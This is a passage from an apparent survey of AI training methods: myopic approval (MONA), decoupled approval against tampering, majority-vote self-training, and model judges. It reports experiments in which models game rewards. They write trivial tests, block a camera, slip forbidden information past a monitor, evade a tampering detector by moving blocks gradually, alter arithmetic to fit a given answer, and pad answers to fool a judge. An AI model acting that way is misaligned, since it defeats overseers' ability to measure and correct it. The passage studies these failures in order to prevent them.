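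A MONA agent can do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval is the return an expert would expect from the next state. Adding the immediate reward gives the expert's action value Q, so the agent always picks the action with the highest Q. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, this policy is at least as good as the expert's.

### Tests that are easy to pass

In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model graded whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. The reward for the program was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for long code. The researchers used 10 to 20 hidden tests per problem to measure how good the programs really were.

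One problem asks for a program that reports whether a triangle is isosceles. If all ten tests use isosceles triangles, every test is valid and correct, but a program that always answers "True" passes them all.

The test grade had a weight of 0.1 relative to the program's reward. Suppose the model's program would pass 60% of a varied set of tests and 100% of an easy set, and the grader gives both sets full marks. Ignoring the smaller penalties and discounting, ordinary training gives the varied tests a reward of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and the easy tests a reward of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. MONA gives both a reward of 0.1, so it gives the model no reason to prefer the easy tests.

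Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with each method, using the same rewards. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on the hidden tests.

MONA didn't reward varied tests either, because the grader didn't score coverage. The model probably wrote varied tests because it already tended to, and training didn't discourage this. The starting point was also artificial, because Gemini was already good at such problems. To leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. Without this prompt, ordinary training still taught the model to cheat, while MONA taught it nothing new.

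In a second task, which simulated loan decisions, a model given ordinary training learned to pass forbidden information to its later step without alerting a monitor, but a model trained with MONA did not.

### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer plans in a small simulated grid. An agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point when a box goes in and loses 0.01 points for every other step. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can get both boxes into the hole and score twice.

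The approval came from the value function of a policy that behaved as intended. The agent pushed in a single box when its planning horizon was one step, but blocked the camera and scored twice when the horizon was long enough. Farquhar and colleagues then added noise to the approval. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, it could do the task without cheating at some horizon.

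The experiment shows that an agent can follow far-sighted approval without learning the hack. But the researchers calculated that approval from a policy that already solved the task properly, so they didn't test whether an overseer could supply it.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), Heath tried replacing the exact approval with a learned one. Heath trained one simple classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first predicted probability minus the second.

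| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary PPO and exact approval come from data the MONA team released. Heath checked those data but didn't repeat the full PPO training, so the figures aren't independent confirmation. Heath did rerun the simpler version of the experiment, which calculates the best policy without a neural network.

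The learned approval prevented hacking in the best run, but the agent rarely did the task. Its average return was −0.363, and doing nothing for the full 50 steps would give −0.50, so it probably ran out of time in most episodes. An agent that can barely push a box into the hole is unlikely to manage the hack, which takes longer. Heath trained these agents for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each version once. With more training, the agents might have learned the task, the hack or both.

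The learned approval also included a direct penalty for predicted hacking, which came from a classifier trained on labelled examples. This experiment doesn't test MONA's main promised benefit, which is preventing hacks that the overseer can't recognise.

### Outcomes bring the problem back

Approval could also come from trying an action and seeing what follows. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version in which a frozen copy of the model finished the task after each action, and the final result served as the approval for that action. Many developers use a similar method to label the steps of a maths solution automatically.

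Multi-step hacking returned because the agent, which had no reason to cooperate with its own later steps, learned to steer the frozen copy instead. In the triangle problem, a frozen programmer who received ten isosceles tests might also write a program that always answered "True". That program would pass, so the easy tests would earn high approval.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval from roughly the safest to the least safe:

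| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how the overseer would finish the task after this action | Rules out steps that the overseer couldn't build on |
| Predicts how useful the action would be if the agent continued | Rules out steps whose value the overseer can't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
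| Finishes the task in a simulator and looks at the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Creates almost the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Has the agent finish the task in the real world | Gives no protection |

The main experiments used the second method. With a prediction market, a hack can earn approval even though nobody observes an outcome. If traders bet on the agent's measured score, they profit from noticing that a hack will work. Keeping outcomes out of the reward therefore isn't enough to prevent such hacks when the overseer relies on accurate predictions of a flawed score.

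### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Myopic training doesn't help when a single action can change its own rating. If an agent can press a button that adds 5 to the displayed approval, pressing it immediately increases the agent's reward.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, address this by having the agent sample two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other. Training then uses the approval to adjust only the probability of the action that the agent asked about. (Everitt and colleagues' decoupled feedback, described earlier, let an agent learn about one state while it was in another.)

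Suppose the agent can work, which the overseer rates 1, or press the button, which the overseer rates 0. The agent currently chooses each half the time.

| Feedback on | Approval observed for working | Approval observed for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| The action taken | 1 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| A separately sampled action | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 on average | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 on average |

With ordinary feedback, pressing the button is rated 4 points higher than working. With decoupled feedback, the button raises the ratings of both actions by the same amount on average, so working keeps its 1-point lead.

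The general proof is similar. Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(s, k) its true approval and c the distortion caused by the action the agent takes. The average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

where ∇log π(k | s) is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make k more likely. The last term splits into a product because the agent samples the two actions independently. It equals zero because the average of ∇log π(k | s) over the policy's own choices is always zero.

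Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks represents the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing the blocks. The approval included no penalty for tampering and came from a network trained on the true rewards. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

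| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Rewards the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, while Q-learning estimates the value of each action. Most of the improvement came from short-sighted training on approval. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across a block on their way to an apple, but didn't go looking for one. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and with the policy gradient method the rate matched that of an agent with nothing to gain from it.

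The detector result shows that an agent trained against a monitor can learn to evade it. The detector caught all tampering by an agent that wasn't trained against it, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The proof assumes that tampering changes the approval of all actions equally. It fails if an action raises only its own rating, as when an argument persuades the overseer that arguing is valuable. The method also assumes that the overseer rates actions accurately, which it may make harder because the overseer must judge actions whose effects nobody sees.

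### Good plans the overseer would reject

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, but they later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because an overseer wouldn't have approved of it.

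Farquhar and colleagues reply that Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a strange strategy that keeps winning must be good. In a task with a flawed reward, a strange strategy with a high score could be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may not be able to tell which. Giving up some discoveries is more reasonable when hacks could do serious damage. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring and fixing individual hacks is usually enough.

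The loss may also be smaller than it first appears. An overseer only needs to recognise a good plan, not invent one, and the agent can explain its reasoning before the overseer judges the plan. But explanations give the agent another way to mislead the overseer. An overseer can also get help from other AI systems. Christiano originally proposed starting with simple agents and improving the overseer and the agent together, which works only if each overseer can keep up with what the next agent knows.

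MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected output without solving the problem. Flattering a user is another single-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect, and that designers should make each step small enough for an overseer to judge accurately. This is a practical argument rather than a guarantee, and steps might have to be extremely small to be safe for a very capable agent.

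### Are plans harder to judge than results?

Someone training an agent to negotiate by email may find it hard to tell whether a particular message was good. With ordinary training, they can give the message a reward of 0, wait for the reply and reward the agent then. Credit assignment links the later reward to the earlier message. With myopic training, the overseer has to judge the message when the agent sends it. Critics of myopic training consider this a major drawback, especially for new strategies, because nobody yet knows the value of their individual steps.

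Defenders of approval-based training argue that when consequences take years to appear, somebody has to predict them under any training method. They add that an overseer doesn't have to work out every consequence. People often judge actions by rules and experience, and can reject a negotiating agent's message because it contains a lie without predicting how the negotiation will end. Critics doubt that such rules are enough to train an agent that outperforms people at unfamiliar tasks.

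There is also a mathematical argument that approval offers nothing new. For any approval function M(s, a), we can define a reward

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ × expected value of [highest M(s′, a′) available in the next state]

An agent trained on the reward R in the ordinary way has the approval M as its optimal action value, so the same behaviour is optimal whether the agent maximises long-term reward or immediate approval. For example, if γ is 1, the overseer rates a message 0.9 and the best next action will be rated 0.8, then the equivalent reward for the message is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

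The equivalence holds when approval and rewards match exactly, but people would make different mistakes in giving each. Defenders of myopic training argue that a small error in a reward can make a disastrous plan optimal, because the agent will search for long routes to the wrongly rewarded state. They say a wrong approval encourages just one bad action, so a dangerous plan would need the overseer to approve of every step. Critics answer that errors in approval may not be independent. An overseer who wrongly thinks a certain result would be wonderful, and judges actions by whether they lead to it, will approve of every step towards it.

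This disagreement depends largely on whether people can judge actions without predicting and evaluating their results. If they can't, approval may contain many of the same errors as a reward, plus errors of prediction. But the critics' reply is weaker when the plan includes a step that the overseer would reject whatever its results. For example, an overseer who overvalues profit might still refuse to approve of hiding losses.

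Both sides agree that short-sighted training needn't produce a short-sighted model. If the overseer approves of actions that help in the long run, a model can predict that approval better by thinking ahead. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's 2020 critique on the risk that a model learns to optimise internally, and they accept that a model might pursue hacks that its training never encouraged.

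Elaborate hacks are hard to find by accident, and the two sides also draw different conclusions from this. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that an agent with no incentive to search for such hacks is unlikely to use them. The other side argues that only an agent that already intends to deceive its overseer would carry out such a hack, so the priority is to prevent that intention, which myopic training may not do. The experiments with small grids and two-step tasks can't settle this, because they test what training reinforces, not what goals a capable model might have for other reasons.

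One proposed way to influence the intention itself is to apply the overseer's judgement inside the agent while it compares plans. A plan to brainwash the overseer would earn high approval after it succeeded, but the overseer as they are now would reject it. People sometimes appear to work like this. Someone who takes pride in honesty because a person they admire values it usually won't try to trick that person into thinking they are honest.

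A real overseer couldn't inspect every plan an agent considers, so the agent would need a learned copy of the overseer's judgement. The copy might be wrong in unfamiliar situations. It would also have the same gaps in knowledge as the overseer, which matters if the agent is working on technology the overseer doesn't understand. Nobody has yet turned the comparison with pride into a complete method for training a safe agent.

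### Approval and hindsight feedback

Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments seem to contradict Farquhar and colleagues' advice against letting approval depend on outcomes. The chatbots in those experiments helped customers more when the rater saw a simulated outcome before giving feedback.

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the two methods address different problems. Falsely telling a shopper that a television has 8K resolution is a single-step hack, which MONA can't prevent. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with agents that use early steps to set up later ones.

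MONA also allows the overseer to investigate before approving an action. Farquhar and colleagues would permit a whole research project, as long as it didn't use the action's actual outcome. An overseer could therefore look up the television's resolution in a product table. The chatbot can't change the table, so it would gain nothing from the false claim. Simulated outcomes can inform the overseer in the same way, so the two approaches are compatible.

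But the simulated outcomes in the shopping experiments depended on a simulated customer as well as the product table. The customer read the chatbot's reply and chose what to buy, so the chatbot could affect the outcome through the customer, much as the agent in the MONA experiment steered the frozen model. In the dishwasher example from the previous section, every simulated fact was correct, but the customer had no reason to complain that the chatbot hadn't mentioned the cheaper machine.

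Protecting the simulated facts from the agent therefore solves only part of the problem. The rater must also be able to recognise any bad result that the agent could steer the user towards. This is feasible for a dishwasher purchase, where the rater could see the full list of prices. It would be much harder for an agent that manages a company's accounts for a year. The agent's early decisions could affect which records the rater later sees, and a realistic simulation would have to include those effects.

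Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future superhuman systems, it will be safer to use foresight and prevent single-step hacks in other ways. Those other ways would have to work well, because the shopping experiments show that foresight can fail badly when raters believe what they read. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test feedback from a simulated user, and Liang and colleagues tested only short advice tasks, which gave the chatbot little chance to set up a later hack. A fairer comparison would use a task that allows both single-step hacks and hacks set up in advance, such as a shopping assistant that also writes the product reviews its rater will later consult.

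## Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers

Most of the signals described so far need something besides the model being trained, such as a known answer, a human rater or an overseer. Some developers instead reward a model for agreement among its own answers. They rely on a model's most common answer being right more often than one picked at random. In the best-of-8 tests described earlier, choosing the most common answer worked better than using any of the four process reward models.

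### Voting on the answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe a typical version of majority-vote training, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question in a batch.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one. This becomes the pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it.
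3. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. A standard algorithm such as GRPO updates the model, and the updated model casts the next round of votes.

If a model answers a question eight times and gets 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once, the most common answer, 12, becomes the pseudo-label, and the model is updated as if a verifier had confirmed that 12 was right. Voting adds almost no computation, because training with known answers already involves sampling a group of responses to each question.

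Related methods reward confidence directly. RENT rewards low entropy, where the entropy of a prediction is

−Σ p log p

and the sum runs over the possible next tokens. A prediction split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and one that gives a single token 99% has an entropy of about 0.06. INTUITOR rewards self-certainty, a similar measure that rises as the model's predictions move away from treating all tokens as equally likely. With either method, a confident wrong answer can earn more than a hesitant right one.

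### Early results

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, trains a model by majority vote on the test questions themselves, without using their answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, collected its results, averaged here over three maths benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | Trained with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.5% | 51.0% | 49.1% |
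| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.3% | 65.0% | 62.0% |

The comparison favours TTRL because it was trained on the test questions, while the models in the last column were trained on other problems. The gains over the untrained models are still large.

Training can make a model more accurate than its original majority vote, so it can do more than teach the model to give that majority answer on its first attempt. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the majority of 64 answers from the 7-billion-parameter model was right 66.4% of the time before training and 85.2% afterwards. Its average single answer also became more accurate than its original majority.

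Shafayat and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on three sets of maths problems, then tested it on problems it had not practised on. Each time, its best accuracy was about double that of the untrained model. With two of the sets, training on majority votes worked about as well as training on known answers. With the third, a challenging collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, the best accuracy from majority votes was about 75% of the final accuracy from known answers.

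### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 35% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, with the other 20% scattered among rarer answers. If it answers 32 times, the common wrong answer wins the vote about 74% of the time, with ties broken at random. This rises to about 82% with 64 answers and 96% with 256.

In a typical group of 20 responses, nine give the common wrong answer, seven give the right one and four give something else. The average reward is 0.45, so each response with the common wrong answer has an advantage of +0.55 and each right one has −0.45. The simple update rule in Shang and colleagues' model changes each answer's logit by its probability times its advantage. One large update (step size 1) raises the common wrong answer from 45% to about 54% and lowers the right answer from 35% to about 28%. In the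 next round, the common wrong answer wins a vote among 32 responses about 95% of the time.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of wrong pseudo-labels. Either the model's favourite answer is wrong, or the favourite is right but loses the vote by chance. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability that the model gives the right one. The chance that a vote among m responses goes against the model's favourite is at most

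exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This shrinks quickly as m grows, so extra votes fix the second problem but not the first. Without outside information, we generally can't tell which questions have the first problem. A unanimous vote could mean that the model is reliably right or that it always makes the same mistake.

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty across three maths benchmarks. In a training run by Wilson and colleagues, the most common answer was right for only 34% of the questions in the first batch.

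Liao and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also depend on difficulty. TTRL raised accuracy from 25.9% to 95.0% on the easiest MATH-500 problems, but only from 22.3% to 47.0% on the hardest. Wrong votes may explain part of the difference, though hard problems are harder to learn from even when the labels are correct. On a set of logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, TTRL lowered another small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%.

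### Collapse

Majority-vote training can also fail suddenly after a period of improvement. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model this way on DAPO, accuracy on the test problems peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. Training with known answers kept improving the model past that point. Accuracy collapsed similarly when they used majority-vote training for more than two passes over an easier set of 12,000 problems.

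As accuracy collapsed, the share of responses that agreed with the majority jumped, so the rewards did not reveal the problem. The KL divergence from the original model also jumped. Shafayat and colleagues read the model's responses and found what looked like random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This is a simple form of reward hacking, because a model that answers "0" to everything always agrees with itself and gets the maximum reward. The researchers suggest stopping training early, using a small set of questions with known answers to detect when accuracy peaks.

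Wang and colleagues' experiments give a better idea of how often such training fails. They trained five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on each of six benchmarks and reported accuracy at the end of training instead of at its peak. Counting their results by outcome gives:

| Method | Better than untrained | Worse than untrained | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL (majority vote) | 23 | 4 | 3 |
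| RENT (low entropy) | 7 | 12 | 11 |

One of the four bad results for TTRL was severe. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on a set of university-level maths questions fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

They also followed one collapse in detail, in which the same model trained for 240 passes on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME competition. Nearly all the pseudo-labels were wrong throughout training. The average share of responses that agreed with the majority rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

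That run shows the feedback loop clearly, but the model had little ability to lose. It was right only 0.8% of the time before training, so right answers could hardly ever win a vote. Another collapsed TTRL run is better evidence that training can destroy existing ability, because Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started with 43.5% accuracy on the university-level questions.

### Keeping the right answer among the samples

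Developers often try to prevent collapse by adding an exploration term, which rewards varied answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) works out how strong this term must be in an idealised model of training on a single question. In this model, an answer's reward is the probability that another response agrees with it, and the exploration term pulls the probability of each of the n possible answers towards 1/n with strength c.

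If c is below 1/n, almost every starting point leads to one answer dominating, and it is the answer that was most common at the start. If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), all the answers end up equally likely. With ten possible answers, these limits are 0.10 and about 0.28. Between them, the result depends on the starting point. If one answer has probability M, which is below ½, and the others share the rest equally, exploration prevents collapse when

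c > [n/(n − 1)] × M(1 − M)

With ten answers, c has to be above about 0.18 if the leading answer starts at 20%, and above 0.27 if it starts at 40%. Collapse is therefore easier to prevent early in training.

However, an exploration term that treats all answers alike can't change their order. In the earlier example, it could keep the right answer from disappearing but couldn't move it from second place to first. A stronger term would only bring the probabilities of the top two answers closer to those of the rarer ones.

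Hwang and Hwang found the same trade-off when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500. A bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 responses was right, but it lowered the accuracy of a single response compared with ordinary TTRL. Such a bonus is most useful if something else can later pick out the right answer.

Hwang and Hwang calculate that a bonus added after GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards has to be about two to three times as strong as one added before.

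### Why a wrong vote can do little harm

The 35% example and Hwang and Hwang's model both treat each question in isolation. In practice, the same network answers every question, and each update combines what it learns from all the questions in a batch. Wilson and colleagues argue that this is why majority-vote training can work even when many of the votes are wrong.

They first measured how much a question's own label affects the model's answer to it. In a batch of 64 to 128 questions, the label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The other questions in the batch caused the rest.

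The first batch of their training run with Qwen3-4B-Base shows the effect. The majority was wrong on 76 of the questions they analysed, yet the combined update raised the expected true reward on 82% of those, as estimated for a very small step in the direction of the update. Rewarding the wrong answers should have made the model worse at these questions, but it was learning how to answer them from the other questions.

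Wilson and colleagues then compared the whole update from majority votes with the update from true labels. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite updates. Even two true-label updates differ if they come from different questions, so the researchers split the questions into halves and used the cosine between the true-label updates from each half as a benchmark. They also estimated what the cosine between the majority-vote and true-label updates would be with an unlimited number of questions.

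| Model | Two true-label updates | Majority-vote and true-label updates | Estimate for unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

Sampling error can push an estimated cosine above 1, the maximum for a true cosine. The estimates for all five models are consistent with the two updates pointing in exactly the same direction on average. The evidence is weaker for the Llama models. For the smaller one, the 95% interval extends down to 0.92, or an angle of about 23°.

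The comparison leaves out questions where all responses had the same true reward, because true labels then produce no update. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, this excluded 92 of 256 questions. Majority votes often produce an update on such questions, and if every response is wrong, that update can only favour a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues included these questions, the estimated cosine fell slightly, to 0.985, but the part of the update pointing in other directions grew considerably.

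Some of the agreement may also come from how the model presents its answers, which has little to do with mathematics. Neither kind of training rewards a response without a readable final answer, so both teach the model to write one. In the parallel run with true labels, the share of readable answers rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wrong labels can change an update in two ways. Let G_true be the update from true labels and G_vote the one from majority votes. Wilson and colleagues write

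G_vote = (1 − β) G_true + E

where E is at right angles to G_true. The number β measures shrinkage, the part of the correct update that the votes fail to deliver. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, so the model still moves in the right direction. Misdirection is the length of E divided by the length of G_true, and it measures how far the votes push the model off course.

How much misdirection remains in a large batch depends on whether the errors from different questions push in a common direction. Suppose we add B vectors, each of typical length s. Let ρ be their coherence, which measures how closely pairs of them align on average. The squared length of the sum is

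B s² [1 + (B − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0, the length grows only as √B, because the vectors partly cancel. If ρ is positive, the length eventually grows in proportion to B.

Proposition 2 in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* applies this formula to the errors and to the correct updates, then divides one by the other. If a share ε of the B questions have wrong pseudo-labels, then

misdirection² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

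Here s_e and ρ_e are the typical length and coherence of the misdirecting errors, and s_g and ρ_g are the same quantities for the true-label updates for individual questions.

For example, suppose 40% of the labels are wrong, errors and correct updates have the same typical length, and the correct updates have a coherence of 0.02. If the errors in a batch of 256 are unrelated, the squared misdirection is 0.4 / (1 + 255 × 0.02), or about 0.066, so the misdirection is about 0.26.

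| Questions in the batch | Misdirection if errors are unrelated | Misdirection if error coherence is also 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

A larger batch removes nearly all the misdirection when errors are unrelated, even though 40% of the labels are still wrong. If the errors are coherent, misdirection never falls below ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g), which is 0.40 here. Without shrinkage, a misdirection of 0.40 turns the update about 22° away from the correct direction. One such update would still mostly help, but the same error could push the model the same way at every step.

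In Wilson and colleagues' measurements, the errors were nearly unrelated to one another. At the start of training, the true-label updates for Qwen3-4B-Base had a coherence of about 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The coherence of the errors was below 0.0005, about what random rewards would produce. This makes sense if the mistakes are specific to each problem. Rewarding the wrong answer 17 on one question may have little in common with rewarding the wrong answer −4 on another, whereas habits such as careful algebra help with many questions.

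### Random and systematic label errors

To test whether the pattern of errors matters more than their number, Wilson and colleagues took true labels for Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses and flipped some of them. In one version, they flipped labels at random. In the other, they marked the longest right responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as right. They then estimated what the cosine between the resulting update and the true-label update would be with unlimited questions.

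| Share of labels changed (approximate) | Chosen at random | Chosen by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random label changes did not affect the direction of the update, just as with the earlier checker whose error rates were constant. If each label has a probability ε of being wrong, the average update shrinks to (1 − 2ε) times the correct one. Changing about 30% of the labels based on response length, however, turned the update slightly away from the correct direction, because training on every question then pushed the model toward short responses.

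Rewards for confidence also favour the same kind of response on every question. Adjusted for response length, the estimated cosine for INTUITOR was 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. This may help explain why RENT did much worse than majority voting in Wang and colleagues' tests, although Wilson and colleagues didn't measure RENT's entropy reward.

### Why some runs improve and others collapse

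Wilson and colleagues' results are compatible with the collapses, because the training runs differed in several ways:

| Training run | Questions per step | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 256 | 26 steps, enough to cover less than a quarter of 29,000 questions |
| Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO | 16 | Peak after 400 to 600 steps, or 6,400 to 9,600 questions out of 17,398 |
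| Wang and colleagues, 2025 AIME | 24 | 240 passes over 30 questions |

In the AIME run, the model voted on the same 30 questions repeatedly, so the errors on one question could add up over time even if they were unrelated to those on the others. A question's own label also matters more in a small batch. Wilson and colleagues found that in a batch of 16 questions, this label accounted for about 1% to 26% of the change in the model's output on that question, depending on the model.

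Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on DAPO peaked before the model had finished one pass through the questions. Repetition also doesn't always cause a collapse. In Liao and colleagues' TTRL runs, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained for 80 passes on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, and its accuracy rose from 7.7% to 15.8%.

Another possible cause is that errors become more alike as training continues. For example, once a habit of giving the same final answer to every question starts to win votes, every question in the batch reinforces it, so larger batches would not cancel it. This explanation fits what Shafayat and colleagues saw after the collapse, but they didn't measure how alike the errors were, and Wilson and colleagues didn't study a run that collapsed.

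Wilson and colleagues found early signs of errors adding up. Over nine steps of majority-vote training, the errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for the true-label updates. The total error therefore grew slightly faster than it would have if the steps were unrelated, but more slowly than the correct signal. If that pattern had continued, the signal would have stayed ahead, so a later collapse would require the errors to become more aligned across steps. They didn't analyse the later part of the run, where the model's outputs became much more random.

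The version of the model that votes also matters. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues replaced the current model's votes with the original model's. The original model's majority answer was right almost as often, on 33% of questions compared with 35%, but its votes produced only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for the current model's votes.

Even in this short run without a collapse, true labels worked better. After 20 steps, majority-vote training had raised the accuracy of a single response on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from true labels. But it had raised the accuracy of the majority of 64 responses only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for true labels. The model had mostly learned to give its usual majority answer more consistently, though training also corrected some wrong majorities. Of the 66 problems at the hardest level where the majority had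 been wrong, the majority was right on 13 after training, and the model had not trained on those problems.

The reason for the remaining gap is unclear. If unrelated errors within each batch were responsible, larger batches should help, but doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't clearly narrow the gap. Wilson and colleagues used a single Qwen model for all their training runs. Other researchers have found that Qwen models can improve even with rewards that have nothing to do with correctness, so majority votes may be less effective with other models.

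## Model judges and a small number of checked answers

Majority voting works only when a program can check whether two answers are the same, so it can't score an essay or an explanation. A language model can evaluate both, so some developers use one as a judge and train on its verdicts, which cost much less than human ratings. The judge may have knowledge that the trained model lacks, but its verdicts can also be wrong or easily swayed by persuasive writing.

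### How a judge's opinion becomes a reward

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, put general questions to the judge that fit every problem in a dataset. The main one is "Is the answer correct?" The judge sees the problem, the whole solution and the final answer extracted from it, but not the true answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the reply "Yes". With several judges and several questions, it becomes

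r = Σⱼ vⱼ Σₖ wₖ log pⱼₖ

where pⱼₖ is the probability that judge j gives to the desired reply to question k, and the designers choose the weights v and w. Training then subtracts the group's average, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by the spread.

When every answer in a group is wrong, a verifier gives them all 0 and the model learns nothing, but this reward can still change the model. Suppose a judge gives five of six wrong answers a 2% chance of being correct and the sixth a 20% chance. Their rewards are about −3.9 and −1.6, so the advantage is −0.38 for each of the five and +1.92 for the sixth. Training pushes the model towards the sixth answer, even though the judge gave it only a 20% chance of being correct.

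In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and judged its own answers. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. Over six runs, the learning curve stayed close to that of a model trained with the true answers. Some of the rise probably came from learning the required answer format, which a model can learn from either kind of training. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge worked about as well as using a judge that changed during training.

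The question the judge is asked also matters. In another experiment, the prompt gave the true answer to each training problem but a randomly picked answer to each test problem. Models trained on matching the true answer, or on "Is the answer correct?", often argued for whatever answer they were given. On one problem, the correct answer was 366 but the prompt gave 540. The model worked out 366 twice, then changed one figure in the sum from 126 to 300 to reach 540. Rentschler and Roberts trained another model with a judge that was asked whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, even a wrong one. That model got over 80% of the test problems right despite the false answers in the prompts.

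A judge can also supplement true answers. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model on reading-comprehension questions, rewarding it for matching the true answer and for giving answers that the judge marked as supported by the passage. On a separate test with passages that contradict common knowledge, the model scored 70.4%, while a model rewarded only for matching scored 61.8%. But its average on the kinds of question it was trained on fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, and on one dataset it did worse than the untrained model.

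### Fooling the judge

When Rentschler and Roberts continued the GSM8K training long after accuracy levelled off, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The model had started to repeat its final answer and to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

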